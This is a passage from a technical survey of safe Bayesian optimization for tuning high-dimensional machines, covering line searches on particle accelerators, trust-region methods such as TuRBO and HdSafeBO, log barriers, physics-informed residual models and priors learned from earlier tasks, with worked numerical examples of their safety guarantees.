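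In the first of these tests, the team detuned the laser and started both methods from the same setting. The 2019 LineBO paper also reports that 600 steps, which took about 15 minutes, gave a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting, which operators had found with the help of a random-walk optimizer.

Stray electrons can damage the machine, but the system that monitors their loss was unavailable for technical reasons. The only active safety limit was therefore the minimum pulse energy, and violating it meant only a weak beam for a moment. This limit also suits a method that always moves uphill, because any setting better than the seed satisfies it.

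The largest run clearly documented as safe had 24 parameters, although the abstract of the LineBO paper describes tuning up to 40 "while satisfying safe operation constraints". The 40-parameter run was probably not a safe one. Its caption attributes it to LineBO rather than SafeLineBO, and the second paper plots it without the threshold that appears in the 24-parameter comparison.

### A proton accelerator with 224 limits

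Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tested a more cautious version on the institute's High-Intensity Proton Accelerator, which shuts off its beam if any of many loss and temperature signals exceeds its limit. They used 224 of these signals as safety constraints.

Their version first tries about 2d certified settings within a small ball around x̂, which closes the gap in DescentLineBO. It then makes ten trials along the line from the old best point through the best point in the ball. With each parameter's range scaled to 1, no trial may be further than 0.1 from the current best point. This limit gives the accelerator's feedback systems less to correct after each change. Without it, the optimization took about 1.5 times as long.

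At low beam intensity with five parameters, Nelder-Mead and a line search without safety constraints triggered shutdowns at steps 12 and 19. The safe line methods reduced beam losses without a shutdown. At full intensity with 16 parameters, the new version completed two runs without a shutdown. A safe variant that changed one parameter at a time triggered a shutdown, and its run ended after 110 steps.

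That failure shows how easily the condition behind a certificate can be violated. In the 16-parameter test, Kirschner and colleagues combined all 224 signals into a single constraint by taking their maximum, and left no safety margin. A maximum can have kinks where one signal overtakes another, which would violate any norm bound. The team suspects that this made the confidence intervals invalid, or that noise pushed a signal over its limit. They recommend a larger margin and shorter length scales. Their low-intensity test used a margin of 10 percent.

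They also recommend showing a plot of the model along the current line to experts, who can then shorten the length scale if the model looks too smooth. This is a practical advantage of searching on lines, because nobody can inspect a plot in 16 dimensions. But the theorem's guarantee no longer holds if the experts adjust the kernel during a run.

In another SwissFEL test, the team included 16 loss monitors as a combined constraint. The team observed no losses during the optimization, so the test did not show whether the method would have respected the limit.

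### Too many trials on too few lines

The version for the proton accelerator needs 2d + 10 trials per line for d parameters, which is 42 for 16 parameters and 90 for 40. With 40 parameters, 600 trials would cover fewer than seven lines. The convergence theorems require far more lines, so well-chosen directions and good starting points explain the good results on the accelerators better than the theorems do.

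SwissFEL can run one or two trials per second, so hundreds of trials are practical there. SafeCtrlBO took 28 seconds per trial on the electric motor, and at that rate 800 trials would take more than six hours. The shared GP also becomes slow after one or two thousand trials unless the program discards data or uses an approximation.

Research on ordinary optimization has found other weaknesses. *BOIDS* (2024) describes LineBO as strong in theory but not competitive with recent high-dimensional methods. It suggests this is because LineBO picks directions at random and a single line offers few settings. BOIDS instead learns its directions from the data. *Adaptive Candidate Point Thompson Sampling for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared a line along the estimated slope with a wider cone, in which each parameter moves in its own uphill direction by an independent amount. The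 line did about as well in some cases but worse overall. Neither paper tests safe exploration, where a wider search region would bring back some of the difficulty of finding certified candidates.

Work on safe line and subspace methods has continued on a small scale. In 2021, De Blasi, Neifer and Gepperth proposed "multi-pronged" safe Bayesian optimization for high dimensions. In *Safe contextual Bayesian optimization integrated in industrial control for self-learning machines* (2023), De Blasi, Bahrami and colleagues group this method with SafeLineBO as a subspace technique that can solve high-dimensional problems safely. They see the growing data set as the remaining obstacle for machines that learn continuously. Their method deletes the less informative measurements and fits local models, and they applied it to a machine that straightens saw blades.

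Bottero and colleagues published a more recent example in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. When there are many parameters, their method searches for the most informative safe trial only along a new random line in each round. Each trial still has to come from the certified safe set, so the safety guarantee is unchanged. But the exploration guarantee assumes a search over the whole space, so it does not cover the line search.

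## Trust regions and local models

A line search restricts the direction of each step but lets the step be as long as the certificate allows. Trust-region methods instead restrict the distance by searching a small box around the best setting found so far. They change all the parameters at once and move the box whenever they find a better setting.

### What a smaller box saves

In a small enough box, a smooth function is close to linear, so with 20 parameters, 21 numbers approximate it: a constant and one slope per axis. For a squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1 and a box one tenth of a length scale wide, the curved part of the function has a variance of at most 0.0012 anywhere in the box. With 10,000 trials and a noise variance of 0.01, the information gain γ is at most 684, compared with a limit of 23,076 for an unstructured function over a large space. For δ = 0.01, this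 reduces the part of β that depends on γ from 215 to 37.

This saving shrinks as the box moves. If one GP keeps all the data, a joint guarantee for the whole run depends on the information gain from all the boxes together, as it does with lines.

A box around a safe setting can contain unsafe settings. If each of 20 parameters may change by 0.1, the corners of the box are 0.45 from its centre, and a random point in the box is typically 0.26 away. A certified ball of radius 0.1 fills about one part in 40 million of the box. A safe method therefore has to check that each setting in the box is safe before trying it.

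### TuRBO and SCBO

In *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019), Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues introduced TuRBO, the best-known trust-region method, for problems without safety limits. They argued that a single global model wrongly assumes the function varies at the same rate everywhere, and that large unexplored regions attract too many trials.

1. Centre a box on the best setting so far. Its volume is L^d for d parameters, and its sides are longer along parameters with longer length scales.
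2. Draw a random function that fits the data and try the setting in the box where that function is best. This is called Thompson sampling.
3. Count the trial as a success if it improves on the best setting, and as a failure otherwise. After several successes in a row, double L. After several failures in a row, halve it.
4. If L falls below a minimum, abandon the box and start a new one.

*Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists settings in which the box's side length L starts at 0.8, doubles after three successes, and has a minimum of 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. Seven halvings in a row from the starting length therefore end a box. With 20 parameters, the first box fills 1.2 percent of the unit cube, and a single halving of L reduces this to about a hundred-millionth of the cube.

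On a robot-pushing task with 14 parameters, TuRBO reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 trials, compared with a reported median of 8.3 after 30,000 trials for an earlier large-scale method. The largest test had 200 parameters. TuRBO can also run several boxes at once, each with its own GP. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) criticizes this design because the separate models share no information and a restart discards data.

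*Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson and Poloczek, 2020) extended the method to constraints with an algorithm called SCBO. SCBO centres its box on the best feasible setting or, if it has found none, on the setting with the smallest total violation. It draws a random function for the objective and for each constraint, then tries the best candidate that satisfies the drawn constraints. If no candidate does, it tries the one with the smallest drawn violation. The largest test was a vehicle design problem with 124 parameters and 68 constraints.

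SCBO is designed to find a feasible final answer, but it does not keep the search itself safe. With one constraint, a setting that has a 10 percent chance of being safe is treated as feasible in 10 percent of the draws. On a test function with ten inputs, a random setting had a probability of only 0.000022 of being feasible. SCBO began that test with ten settings spread over the whole space, almost certainly all infeasible. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine each infeasible setting could cause an accident.

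### HdSafeBO

HdSafeBO, Wei and colleagues' method for robots with many parameters, combines a trust region, a safety test and an embedding. A setting x is safe if g(x) ≥ 0, where g is an unknown safety function. Each round has five steps.

1. Map all past settings into a space with fewer dimensions, and fit one GP to the objective and another to g.
2. Place a box around the best safe setting so far.
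3. Keep the points in the box where μ + βσ ≥ 0, with μ and σ from the GP for g.
4. Choose among these points by Thompson sampling, map the choice back to the original parameters, and run the trial.
5. Count the trial as a success only if it was safe and improved on the best score. Otherwise count it as a failure. Double or halve the box as in TuRBO.

If the box reaches its minimum size, HdSafeBO restores the initial size and keeps the data. An unsafe trial affects the size of the box no more than a safe trial without improvement does, so the box may stay the same size after a single unsafe trial.

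HdSafeBO differs from SafeOpt in step 3. SafeOpt requires the lower end of the interval to clear the threshold, while HdSafeBO requires only the upper end to do so and therefore keeps every setting that could plausibly be safe. HdSafeBO guarantees that each trial is safe with probability at least α, and α determines which values of β are allowed.

The theorem assumes the Bayesian case described earlier, in which g is a random draw from the GP and g(x) is therefore normally distributed around μ. The riskiest setting that step 3 can admit has μ = −βσ. It is safe if a standard normal variable exceeds β, which has probability 1 − Φ(β), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The guarantee therefore requires

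$$1 - \Phi(\beta) \ge \alpha$$

The left side is below one half for any positive β, so the optimistic test is valid only when the user requires a per-step safety probability below 50 percent. A requirement above 50 percent makes β negative, and the test then uses the lower end of the interval, as SafeOpt does.

| Condition for trying a setting | Guaranteed probability that it is safe |
|---|---|
| μ + 2σ ≥ 0 | 2.3% |
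| μ + σ ≥ 0 | 15.9% |
| μ ≥ 0 | 50% |
| μ − σ ≥ 0 | 84.1% |
| μ − 2σ ≥ 0 | 97.7% |

Wei and colleagues state the one-half limit themselves. In all their main experiments they set β to 2, which corresponds to the first row. They also refitted the kernel after each round, which the proof does not allow for.

A second theorem limits the total size of the violations, V_T = Σ max(0, −g(x_t)), over T trials. With probability at least 1 − δ,

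$$\mathbb{E}[V_T] \le (1-\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,b_T\,\gamma_T}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}} $$

where λ is the noise variance and b_T is the square of the multiplier that Srinivas and colleagues use in round T for a finite list of candidates. The average violation per trial shrinks over time if γ grows more slowly than T, and a smaller search region lowers γ. But the bound is very loose for runs of realistic length. With 500 trials, 10,000 candidates, a noise variance of 0.01, δ = 0.05, β = 2 and a γ of only 100, it allows a total violation of about 2,040. If g has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, choosing 500 settings blindly gives an expected total of only 200.

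### When an embedding can preserve distances

HdSafeBO's guarantee also holds for the original parameters if the embedding is isometric, meaning it preserves distances. For a kernel that depends only on distance, the GP then makes the same predictions in both spaces.

A lower-dimensional embedding can preserve all distances only on part of a high-dimensional space. For example, a 1,000-dimensional space can contain 1,001 points that are all equally far from one another, but a 50-dimensional space can contain only 51.

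Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a data set varies most. If it keeps 50 of them, the reduced space corresponds to a flat 50-dimensional slice of the original space, and distances within that slice are preserved exactly. Every trial that HdSafeBO chooses lies in the slice, so the guarantee holds for those trials under the theorem's other assumptions. As with a random embedding, the search cannot reach any setting outside the slice.

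Initial data from outside the slice can invalidate the safety guarantee. Suppose a safe setting lies one length scale away from the slice. PCA maps it to the nearest point in the slice, and the model treats that point as the one measured. Under a squared-exponential kernel, the true correlation between the values at the two points is only 0.61. In the one-trial example from the first section, points with a correlation below 0.71 could not be certified, so even SafeOpt could wrongly certify the projected point. The slice therefore has to pass through the safe seed.

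A neural network can learn a curved surface instead of a flat slice, but it then cannot preserve all the straight-line distances that the usual kernels use. Unrolling a sheet of paper, for example, keeps distances along the paper but changes distances across the roll. For one task, Wei and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct data, to keep distances roughly proportional. The correlation between original and compressed distances was 0.97, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary autoencoder. The distances between individual pairs of points can still be far off, and one such pair can make an unsafe setting look safe. Wei and colleagues warn of this risk and advise checking the embedding before any experiment.

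### Results in simulation and with a patient

The first test used random functions of 1,000 inputs, on which SafeOpt could not expand its safe set. HdSafeBO searched a 50-dimensional PCA space. Each of the 100 runs had 500 trials, including 200 starting points.

| Method | Best safe score | Safe trials | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HdSafeBO | 3.96 | 81% | 27.4 |
| LineBO | 3.07 | 78% | 36.6 |
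| SCBO | 2.97 | 77% | 39.1 |
| Three other methods | 2.7 to 2.91 | 77% to 78% | 38.7 to 39.6 |

The improvement in score is much clearer than the improvement in safety. The safety threshold was −0.75, so if the random functions had a variance of 1, about 77 percent of settings chosen at random would be safe. The other methods were therefore no safer than chance, and HdSafeBO was only slightly safer.

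The second test was a simulated hand that had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The controller computed the activity of 55 muscles from 65 observations, using 3,575 weights. PCA reduced the 55 muscles to five patterns of combined activity and the weights to 325. A trial was unsafe if the bottle landed too fast. The methods compared with HdSafeBO all failed to improve the controller in the full space. In the reduced space, SCBO and LineBO never achieved a positive reward, and the others improved more slowly and had more unsafe trials than HdSafeBO. To find the five patterns, the team first trained another learning program on the simulated task for 150,000 steps without safety limits, so using this approach on a real machine would require a safe source of such data.

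Varying β between 0 and 16 changed the results of this test only slightly. The guaranteed chance of safety is 50 percent at β = 0 and practically zero at β = 16, so the theorem does not explain the observed safety. Removing the trust region made the search less safe, and removing the optimistic test led to more unsafe trials early on.

Wei and colleagues also used HdSafeBO to choose stimulation settings for a paraplegic patient with an array of 16 electrodes implanted at the spinal cord, aiming to activate one muscle group at a time. After 132 starting trials with settings from clinical practice, the researchers ran 504 more over a month. HdSafeBO chose the settings for 441 of these, and therapists chose the rest. Selectivity improved for seven of eight muscles. The patient and the therapists rated three of HdSafeBO's settings as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but no pain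 or injury occurred.

Three of the 441 trials were unsafe, or 0.7 percent. If the trials were independent and equally risky, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the unsafe rate is 1.8 percent. That is far better than the theorem guarantees, probably because the team allowed only settings consistent with clinical experience. They caution that HdSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. The study also provides little evidence about high dimensions, since each stimulation setting consists of 17 numbers, which the team converted to a 728-pixel image and then compressed to 16 numbers.

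### Following an estimated slope

Another kind of local search estimates which way is uphill and steps that way. GIBO, the method in *Local policy search with Bayesian optimization* (Müller, von Rohr and Trimpe, 2021), does this with a GP. The derivative of a GP is also a GP, so the measured scores give a prediction of the slope at the current setting, with a variance for each parameter. GIBO tests several nearby settings, each chosen to reduce the sum of these variances the most, then moves uphill along the predicted slope. The variances do not depend on the measured scores, so a program can plan all the tests for one step in advance.

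GIBO assumes the objective is a draw from a known GP with a twice-differentiable kernel. On random functions of up to 36 inputs, with 300 trials each, it beat standard Bayesian optimization for every number of inputs tested except four. The length scales increased with the number of inputs to keep the problems about equally hard. GIBO also tuned up to 36 parameters of simulated robots and reached the target rewards in fewer trials than a method with random probes.

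GIBO has no safety constraint, so a safe version would have to certify both its probes and its steps. *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske, 2020) offers a more careful local search. Müller and colleagues describe it as staying close to past samples, as measured by the kernel. Predictions are more reliable there because σ is small. But a reliable prediction can still be below the safety threshold, so closeness alone does not certify that a point is safe.

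### Log barriers

Log-barrier methods include safety in the choice of step size, and they need no GP. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search*, proposed an early version. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improved it and called the result LB-SGD. The task is to minimize a cost f⁰ while keeping m constraint functions f¹, …, fᵐ at or below zero. LB-SGD follows the downhill slope of

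$$B_\eta(x) = f^0(x) - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\left(-f^i(x)\right)$$

The logarithm makes B_η rise to infinity at the edge of the safe region, so the downhill direction turns away from the edge as the search approaches it. A smaller η lets the search get closer.

A long step could still jump over the edge, so the length s of each step has to satisfy, for every constraint,

$$s \le \frac{a}{2|\theta| + \sqrt{aM}}$$

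Here a is the current margin −fⁱ(x), θ is the slope of the constraint in the direction of the step, and M limits how fast that slope can change. Over a distance s, the constraint can rise by at most |θ|s + Ms²/2. The formula keeps this rise to at most half the margin, a/2. With a margin of 0.1 and M = 1, a step straight toward the edge with slope 1 can be up to 0.043 long, and a step parallel to the edge can be up to 0.32 long. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

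When measurements are noisy, the program uses a low estimate of the margin and a high estimate of the slope. It divides the allowed failure probability among all constraints and steps, so the guarantee holds jointly for the whole run. If it can measure only scores, it estimates slopes from random points on a small sphere around the current setting, and a similar formula also keeps those points safe.

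The proofs assume a bounded safe region, noise with a known limit, known upper limits on the slopes and curvatures, and a starting point with some margin. They also assume that, near the edge of the region, some direction always leads away from all the nearby constraints at once. With d parameters, and ignoring logarithms, the number of measurements is at most on the order of the noise variance times the following expression.

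| Problem | What the method finds | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth problem | A point where no small safe step helps much | d²/ε⁷ |
| Convex | A setting within ε of the best | d²/ε⁶ |
| Strongly convex (curved upward everywhere) | A setting within ε of the best | d²/ε⁵ |

Going from 20 to 40 parameters multiplies these numbers by four. For a global search with a Matérn kernel, ν = 2.5 and ε = 0.1, the same change multiplies the rate (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) by 100 million. High accuracy still requires many measurements, however. With 20 parameters, a noise variance of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the first row gives 40 million measurements, and halving ε multiplies that by 128.

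The constants also depend strongly on the number of constraints, m. The proof guarantees that the margin never falls below cη, where c is at most ½(1/(8m + 4))^m. This maximum is 0.04 for one constraint and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for ten, and the theorem's bound on the number of steps grows as c shrinks. If each of the d parameters has an unknown upper and lower limit, m is 2d and the bound is exponential in d. One of Usmanova and colleagues' tests has this form, and LB-SGD did well on it with up to four parameters, so the bound is probably pessimistic.

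The largest direct comparison of LB-SGD with LineBO had 20 parameters. When the best setting lay on the edge of the safe region, LineBO tended to get stuck, because few random directions from a point near the edge are safe and also improve the result. LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took 1,038 seconds for the same number of trials. When the best setting lay well inside the safe region, LineBO could still be very efficient.

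Usmanova and colleagues also trained a policy with about 588,400 parameters to steer simulated robots around obstacles. They started from a policy trained on an easier version of the task, then switched to the harder one. LB-SGD kept the cost within its limit on all three robots, while a standard method exceeded it after the switch. LB-SGD's policies performed slightly worse at the task.

This run shows that the update takes little enough computation to use on a large network, but the theorem does not cover the run. The slopes came from a learned model of the robot and its surroundings, and Usmanova and colleagues state that this violates their assumptions about the measurements. Even if the proof had applied, the guarantee would have covered only the expected cost.

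### Local optima and separate safe regions

TuRBO escapes a poor local optimum by starting a new box elsewhere. A safe learner cannot do this, because it has no certificate for the new starting point. LB-SGD stays in the safe region that contains its seed and may stop at a local optimum there. HdSafeBO can move to a separate safe region if its box is large enough to include that region, but only because its optimistic test admits uncertified settings.

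Local optima may be less of a problem than they seem. In *The Behavior and Convergence of Local Bayesian Optimization*, Wu, Garnett and colleagues (2023) found that single local optima of random functions drawn from GPs were surprisingly good compared with what a global method could be expected to find. They also gave the first rigorous convergence rates for GIBO's type of search.

Safety limits can add stopping points that the score does not have. In the U-shaped example from the previous section, a log-barrier search would stop near the inner edge of the left arm, much as LineBO does, even though the score has only one peak.

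## Physics models, residuals and priors learned from related tasks

The line searches and trust regions above start from little more than a kernel and a safe seed, but engineers usually know more. For example, they can write down most of a drone's equations of motion, and they may have a simulator or records from similar machines. A learner that uses this knowledge needs less data of its own, but errors in the knowledge also affect the certificate.

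### Learning only the model's error

A residual model splits the unknown function into two parts,

$$f(z) = h(z) + g(z)$$

where h is a known physical model, g is its unknown error, and z combines the state and the action. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Jagdt and colleagues both describe a machine's dynamics this way. After each step, the program subtracts the predicted next state h(z) from the measured one, and the GP learns g from the differences. The prediction for f is then h(z) + μ(z). Far from the data it returns to the physical model rather than to zero.

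The norm bound B now applies to g instead of f. At a point about which the data contain no information, it gives

$$|f(z) - h(z)| = |g(z)| \le \|g\|\sqrt{k(z,z)} \le B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$$

This bound involves no measurements, so it holds with certainty if B is valid. Halving B halves the starting uncertainty everywhere. (The general formula for β is looser here, because it includes a noise term even when there are no data, so a program should use whichever bound is smaller.)

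The same split works for a controller's safety score, with a simulator's prediction as h. Suppose the predicted score is 2 at the seed and falls by 1 per unit of distance, the threshold is 0, and the kernel's prior variance is 1. With B = 1, every setting within a distance of 1 is certified before the first trial. Reducing B to 0.5 increases that distance to 1.5, which makes the first safe set 2.25 times as large with two parameters and 58 times with ten.

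The benefit is smaller once data arrive, because the noise term in β depends on the information gain and not on B. If that term is 9, as in the earlier example with ten distinct settings, reducing B from 20 to 10 lowers β from 29 to 19.

A physical model can also make B larger. Suppose f is a single kernel bump of norm 1, and h is the same bump centred elsewhere. If the correlation between the two centres is c, the residual has norm √(2 − 2c), which is 0.45 for c = 0.9 and 1.34 for c = 0.1. Below a correlation of 0.5, the norm exceeds 1 and the engineer would do better with no model. If the model has kinks, for example because it interpolates linearly in a table, the residual has them too, and its norm is infinite under the usual smooth kernels. Jagdt and colleagues require h to be twice continuously differentiable.

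### Fewer inputs for a quadrotor

A small residual may still depend on every input. Physical knowledge can also help in a separate way, by identifying inputs that cannot affect the residual.

A full quadrotor model has twelve state coordinates and four motor commands, so the GP for its dynamics has 16 inputs. However, much of the dynamics is already known. Velocity is the rate of change of position, and geometry determines how the orientation changes with the angular rates. If the engineer also knows the mass, the inertia and the thrust of each rotor, the main unknown may be air drag, which in a simple model depends only on the three components of velocity.

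| | All dynamics unknown | Only drag unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the GP | 16 | 3 |
| Grid with five points per axis | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 125 |
| Time to measure the grid once, at 20 per second | 242 years | 6 seconds |
| Information gain γₙ (Matérn, ν = 2.5) | n^0.76 | n^0.38 |
| Usual error bound γₙ/√n | grows like n^0.26 | shrinks like n^−0.13 |

The times are lower limits because a drone cannot change velocity instantly. The larger benefit, shown in the last row, is that the usual proof of progress works again with three inputs.

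This reduction assumes that no other variable affects the residual. Close to the ground, rotors produce extra lift, so the true residual also depends on height. A GP with only velocities as inputs, trained on flights at five metres, would give the same small standard deviation at ten centimetres. The error resembles a missed interaction in an additive model, and a larger β may not correct it.

Known kinematics do not simplify every part of the problem. A Lyapunov check still has to cover all twelve state coordinates, even if the GP has only three inputs. In a SafeOpt-style search over controller gains, the score depends on how the gains affect the whole flight, so knowing the kinematics doesn't remove any gains from the search.

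Sometimes engineers know the formula for the residual but not its coefficients. Drag might be c₁v + c₂v|v| along each axis, which leaves two numbers to estimate. Measurements at a few different speeds then determine the drag at all speeds. Schoellig and colleagues note that Bayesian regression of this kind is overconfident if the chosen terms are wrong.

### Symmetry and conserved energy

A kernel can encode physical laws directly. If a pendulum behaves identically on both sides, its dynamics satisfy f(−z) = −f(z), and the kernel

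$$k_{\text{odd}}(z,z') = \tfrac12\left(k(z,z') - k(z,-z')\right)$$

allows only functions with this property. A measurement on the left then counts as a measurement on the right too. Mirror symmetry saves at most a factor of two in data, while a continuous symmetry removes an input. For example, a drone in open, still air behaves the same wherever it is, which removes the three position coordinates.

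For a frictionless machine, a GP can model the total energy H as a function of positions q and momenta p. Hamilton's equations, q̇ = ∂H/∂p and ṗ = −∂H/∂q, then give the motion. Because derivatives of a GP are also GPs, the predictions of q̇ and ṗ still have a mean and a standard deviation. This approach learns one function instead of one for each state coordinate, but that function has as many inputs as each of the functions it replaces.

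The standard confidence bound holds for any kernel fixed in advance, so it applies to these kernels if the real machine obeys the law exactly and the norm bound is valid. A bent shaft breaks the mirror symmetry, and friction or a delayed motor command breaks energy conservation. If the pendulum's symmetry is broken, data from swings to the left could certify an unsafe swing to the right. Adding a residual with an ordinary kernel can account for such deviations, but it widens the confidence interval.

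### Choosing a prior from earlier runs

When no equations are available, records from similar machines can take their place. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) introduces SaMBO, which learns the GP's prior from such records. It is often unclear how to choose a kernel's settings for an unknown function, a problem that SaMBO addresses and that Stenger and colleagues also raise.

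SaMBO first chooses a length scale and a prior variance with two measures, which it computes from the old data.

1. Take the trials of one earlier task in order. Fit the GP to the first t trials and predict the rest.
2. For each of 20 confidence levels between 80 and 100 percent, check whether the intervals contain at least that share of the remaining scores. The share of levels that pass is the calibration score.
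3. Record the average standard deviation of the same predictions. A smaller value means sharper, more useful intervals.
4. Average both measures over all values of t and all tasks.
5. Pick the length scale and variance with the smallest average standard deviation among those with a perfect calibration score.

Each evaluation requires many GP fits, so Rothfuss and colleagues designed a "frontier search" that needs few evaluations. Raising the kernel's variance or shortening its length scale widens the intervals and generally improves calibration. If one pair of values passes the calibration test, the search can discard every pair with a higher variance and a shorter length scale, since those intervals would be wider than necessary. If a pair fails, the search can discard every pair with a lower variance and a longer length scale. Twenty evaluations were enough to get close to the best pair.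 The rule for length scales is empirical and can fail when the kernel's variance is smaller than that of the data, so the team standardized the data and searched only variances of at least 1.

SaMBO then trains neural networks to supply the GP's mean and kernel. It uses F-PACOH, a method from Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*. The training rewards a good fit to the old tasks and penalizes differences from an ordinary GP, which has the settings from the frontier search. These differences are measured at a set of points, some of them drawn at random from the whole search space, so the prior should stay close to the ordinary GP where the old tasks provide no data. Finally, SaMBO runs SafeOpt, or a more goal-directed relative called GoOSE, with the learned prior.

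The tests used two families of synthetic functions and a simulation of Argus, a high-precision positioning robot for wafer inspection. The robot's tasks were movements from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres long, and the safety constraint limited vibration.

| Problem | Tuned parameters | Earlier tasks | Trials per earlier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelback functions | 2 | 40 | 100 |
| Eggholder functions | 2 | 40 | 200 |
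| Argus controller | 3 | 20 | 400 |

SaMBO found good settings much faster than SafeOpt and GoOSE on all three, and no run violated a safety limit. Those two baselines used the kernel settings from the frontier search, so the extra speed came from SaMBO's learned mean and kernel. On the Camelback functions, SaMBO with GoOSE ended within about 0.02 of the optimum after 100 trials, while GoOSE alone was more than 0.1 away. Doubling the number of earlier tasks helped more than doubling the number of trials in each task.

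The safety evidence is weaker than it would be if every run used a different task. Each problem had at least four new tasks, with five runs on each. If four tasks produce no failures, the share of all tasks with failures could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Borrowing measurements from a simulator

A multi-task GP uses the old measurements as noisy evidence about the new machine. Its kernel multiplies the usual k(x, x′) by a correlation ρ between the two tasks. If the prior variance is 1 and a simulator gives an exact score s at some setting, the prediction for the real machine at that setting is ρs, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

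With a simulated score of 2, a threshold of 0 and β = 2, the setting is certified if ρ exceeds 0.71. This limit is the same as in the one-trial example from the first section, because the GP models another task much like another location. But the simulated measurement can be taken at any setting, including those that would wreck the real machine.

Data from a related task lets a safe learner cross gaps between safe regions, which SafeOpt cannot do. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove a version of this limitation and use such data to overcome it. In their experiments, the method explored several disconnected safe regions and needed less data than methods without transfer. It also precomputes the part of the model that depends on the old data, so a large amount of old data slows each trial less.

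How much a simulated score counts now depends on the correlation ρ, which is hard to estimate from a few trials. In *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026) tested the standard model on a function of one input with two related source tasks, each with a true correlation of 0.8 with the target. With five measurements of the target and four of each source, a typical fit estimated the correlations as +1.00 and −0.95. With an estimate of +1.00, the model would treat every simulated score as a measurement of the real machine.

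Better fitting cannot fully solve this. Even when both tasks are measured at the same N settings, Hvarfner and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is at least about

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{N(1+\rho^2)}$$

For a true correlation of 0.5 and five shared settings, the standard error is therefore at least 0.3, so an estimate of 0.8 would not be unusual. With a simulated score of 2, that estimate gives a lower bound of 0.4, which certifies the setting, while the true correlation gives a lower bound of −0.73.

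One study of ordinary optimization recommends fitting a separate mean and scale for each task, ruling out negative correlations, and measuring some of the same settings in both tasks. On simple problems, these changes restored performance to that of a GP without any old data, but failures persisted on harder ones. For safety, ruling out negative correlations doesn't help when the correlation is too high.

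### When the prior is confidently wrong

Suppose twenty earlier robots all scored close to 1 at some high-gain setting, and the learned prior there has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Data from a new robot would correct an error in this prior, but with a threshold of 0, any β below 5 certifies the setting before the robot has moved. If the new robot has a heavier arm and its true score at that setting is −1, its first trial there is unsafe.

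One reply is to widen the intervals to allow for a wrong prior. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, do this for unknown task correlations. They draw many plausible correlation matrices from their distribution given the data, and prove a bound that covers a chosen share of that distribution. The resulting multiplier is

$$\lambda\,\frac{2\|y\|}{\sigma_n} + \gamma_\Sigma\,\beta$$

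where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of all measured scores, σ_n is the noise level, and λ and γ_Σ measure how far the plausible matrices differ. Under the theorem's conditions λ is at least 1. With 100 scores of typical size 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the first term alone is therefore at least 200, far too large for a safe set to grow.

In their experiments, Lübsen and colleagues set λ to zero and used a β of 2 (4 in their notation, which squares it). They argue that the full bound protects all tasks, while only the real machine needs protection. The theorem doesn't cover these settings, so the experiments don't test its guarantee. In simulation, they tuned the laser synchronization system of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser, with 15 simulator evaluations for each trial on the main task. On a chain of five lasers, the method beat a SafeOpt-like method and a safe line search. Even a simulator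 whose disturbance models were slightly wrong helped, so the approach looks useful.

Uncertain length scales cause a similar problem that grows with dimension. Lübsen and colleagues build on a 2022 bound by Alexandre Capone, Armin Lederer and Sandra Hirche. The multiplier in that bound contains the square root of a product with one factor for each input, the ratio of its longest plausible length scale to its shortest. If that ratio is two for every input, the multiplier grows by a factor of 2 with two inputs, 32 with ten and 1,024 with twenty.

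A prior's calibration can also be tested on earlier tasks held out of training, which catches overconfidence on familiar machines. But twenty held-out tasks without a failure are compatible with failures on up to 14 percent of similar tasks. The old data may also leave out the most important cases. SaMBO's records contained only safe observations, so its calibration test included no predictions in unsafe regions, and a kernel too smooth to represent a sudden drop in safety could pass.

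A program can also look for signs that the new machine lies outside the old family by repeating trials at the seed and comparing the scores with the prior's prediction. In the heavier-arm example, a difference of ten standard deviations would be obvious, but only at the unsafe setting. Seeds are usually cautious settings that work on almost every machine, so the new robot may look normal there. Passing a test at the seed therefore does not certify the prior at other settings, although failing it can justify rejecting the prior.

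Recent methods rely on the family of training tasks in other ways. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) trains a neural network on simulated functions to choose trials without GP calculations during the run. It assumes that real functions follow the same GP priors as the simulated ones. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) trains a program to estimate the probability of staying safe indefinitely, given the machine's state and its current belief about which task it faces. This accounts for uncertainty within the family, but the belief can be wrong for a machine outside it. A prior can also be a cautious policy, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026).

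### How much data a better prior saves

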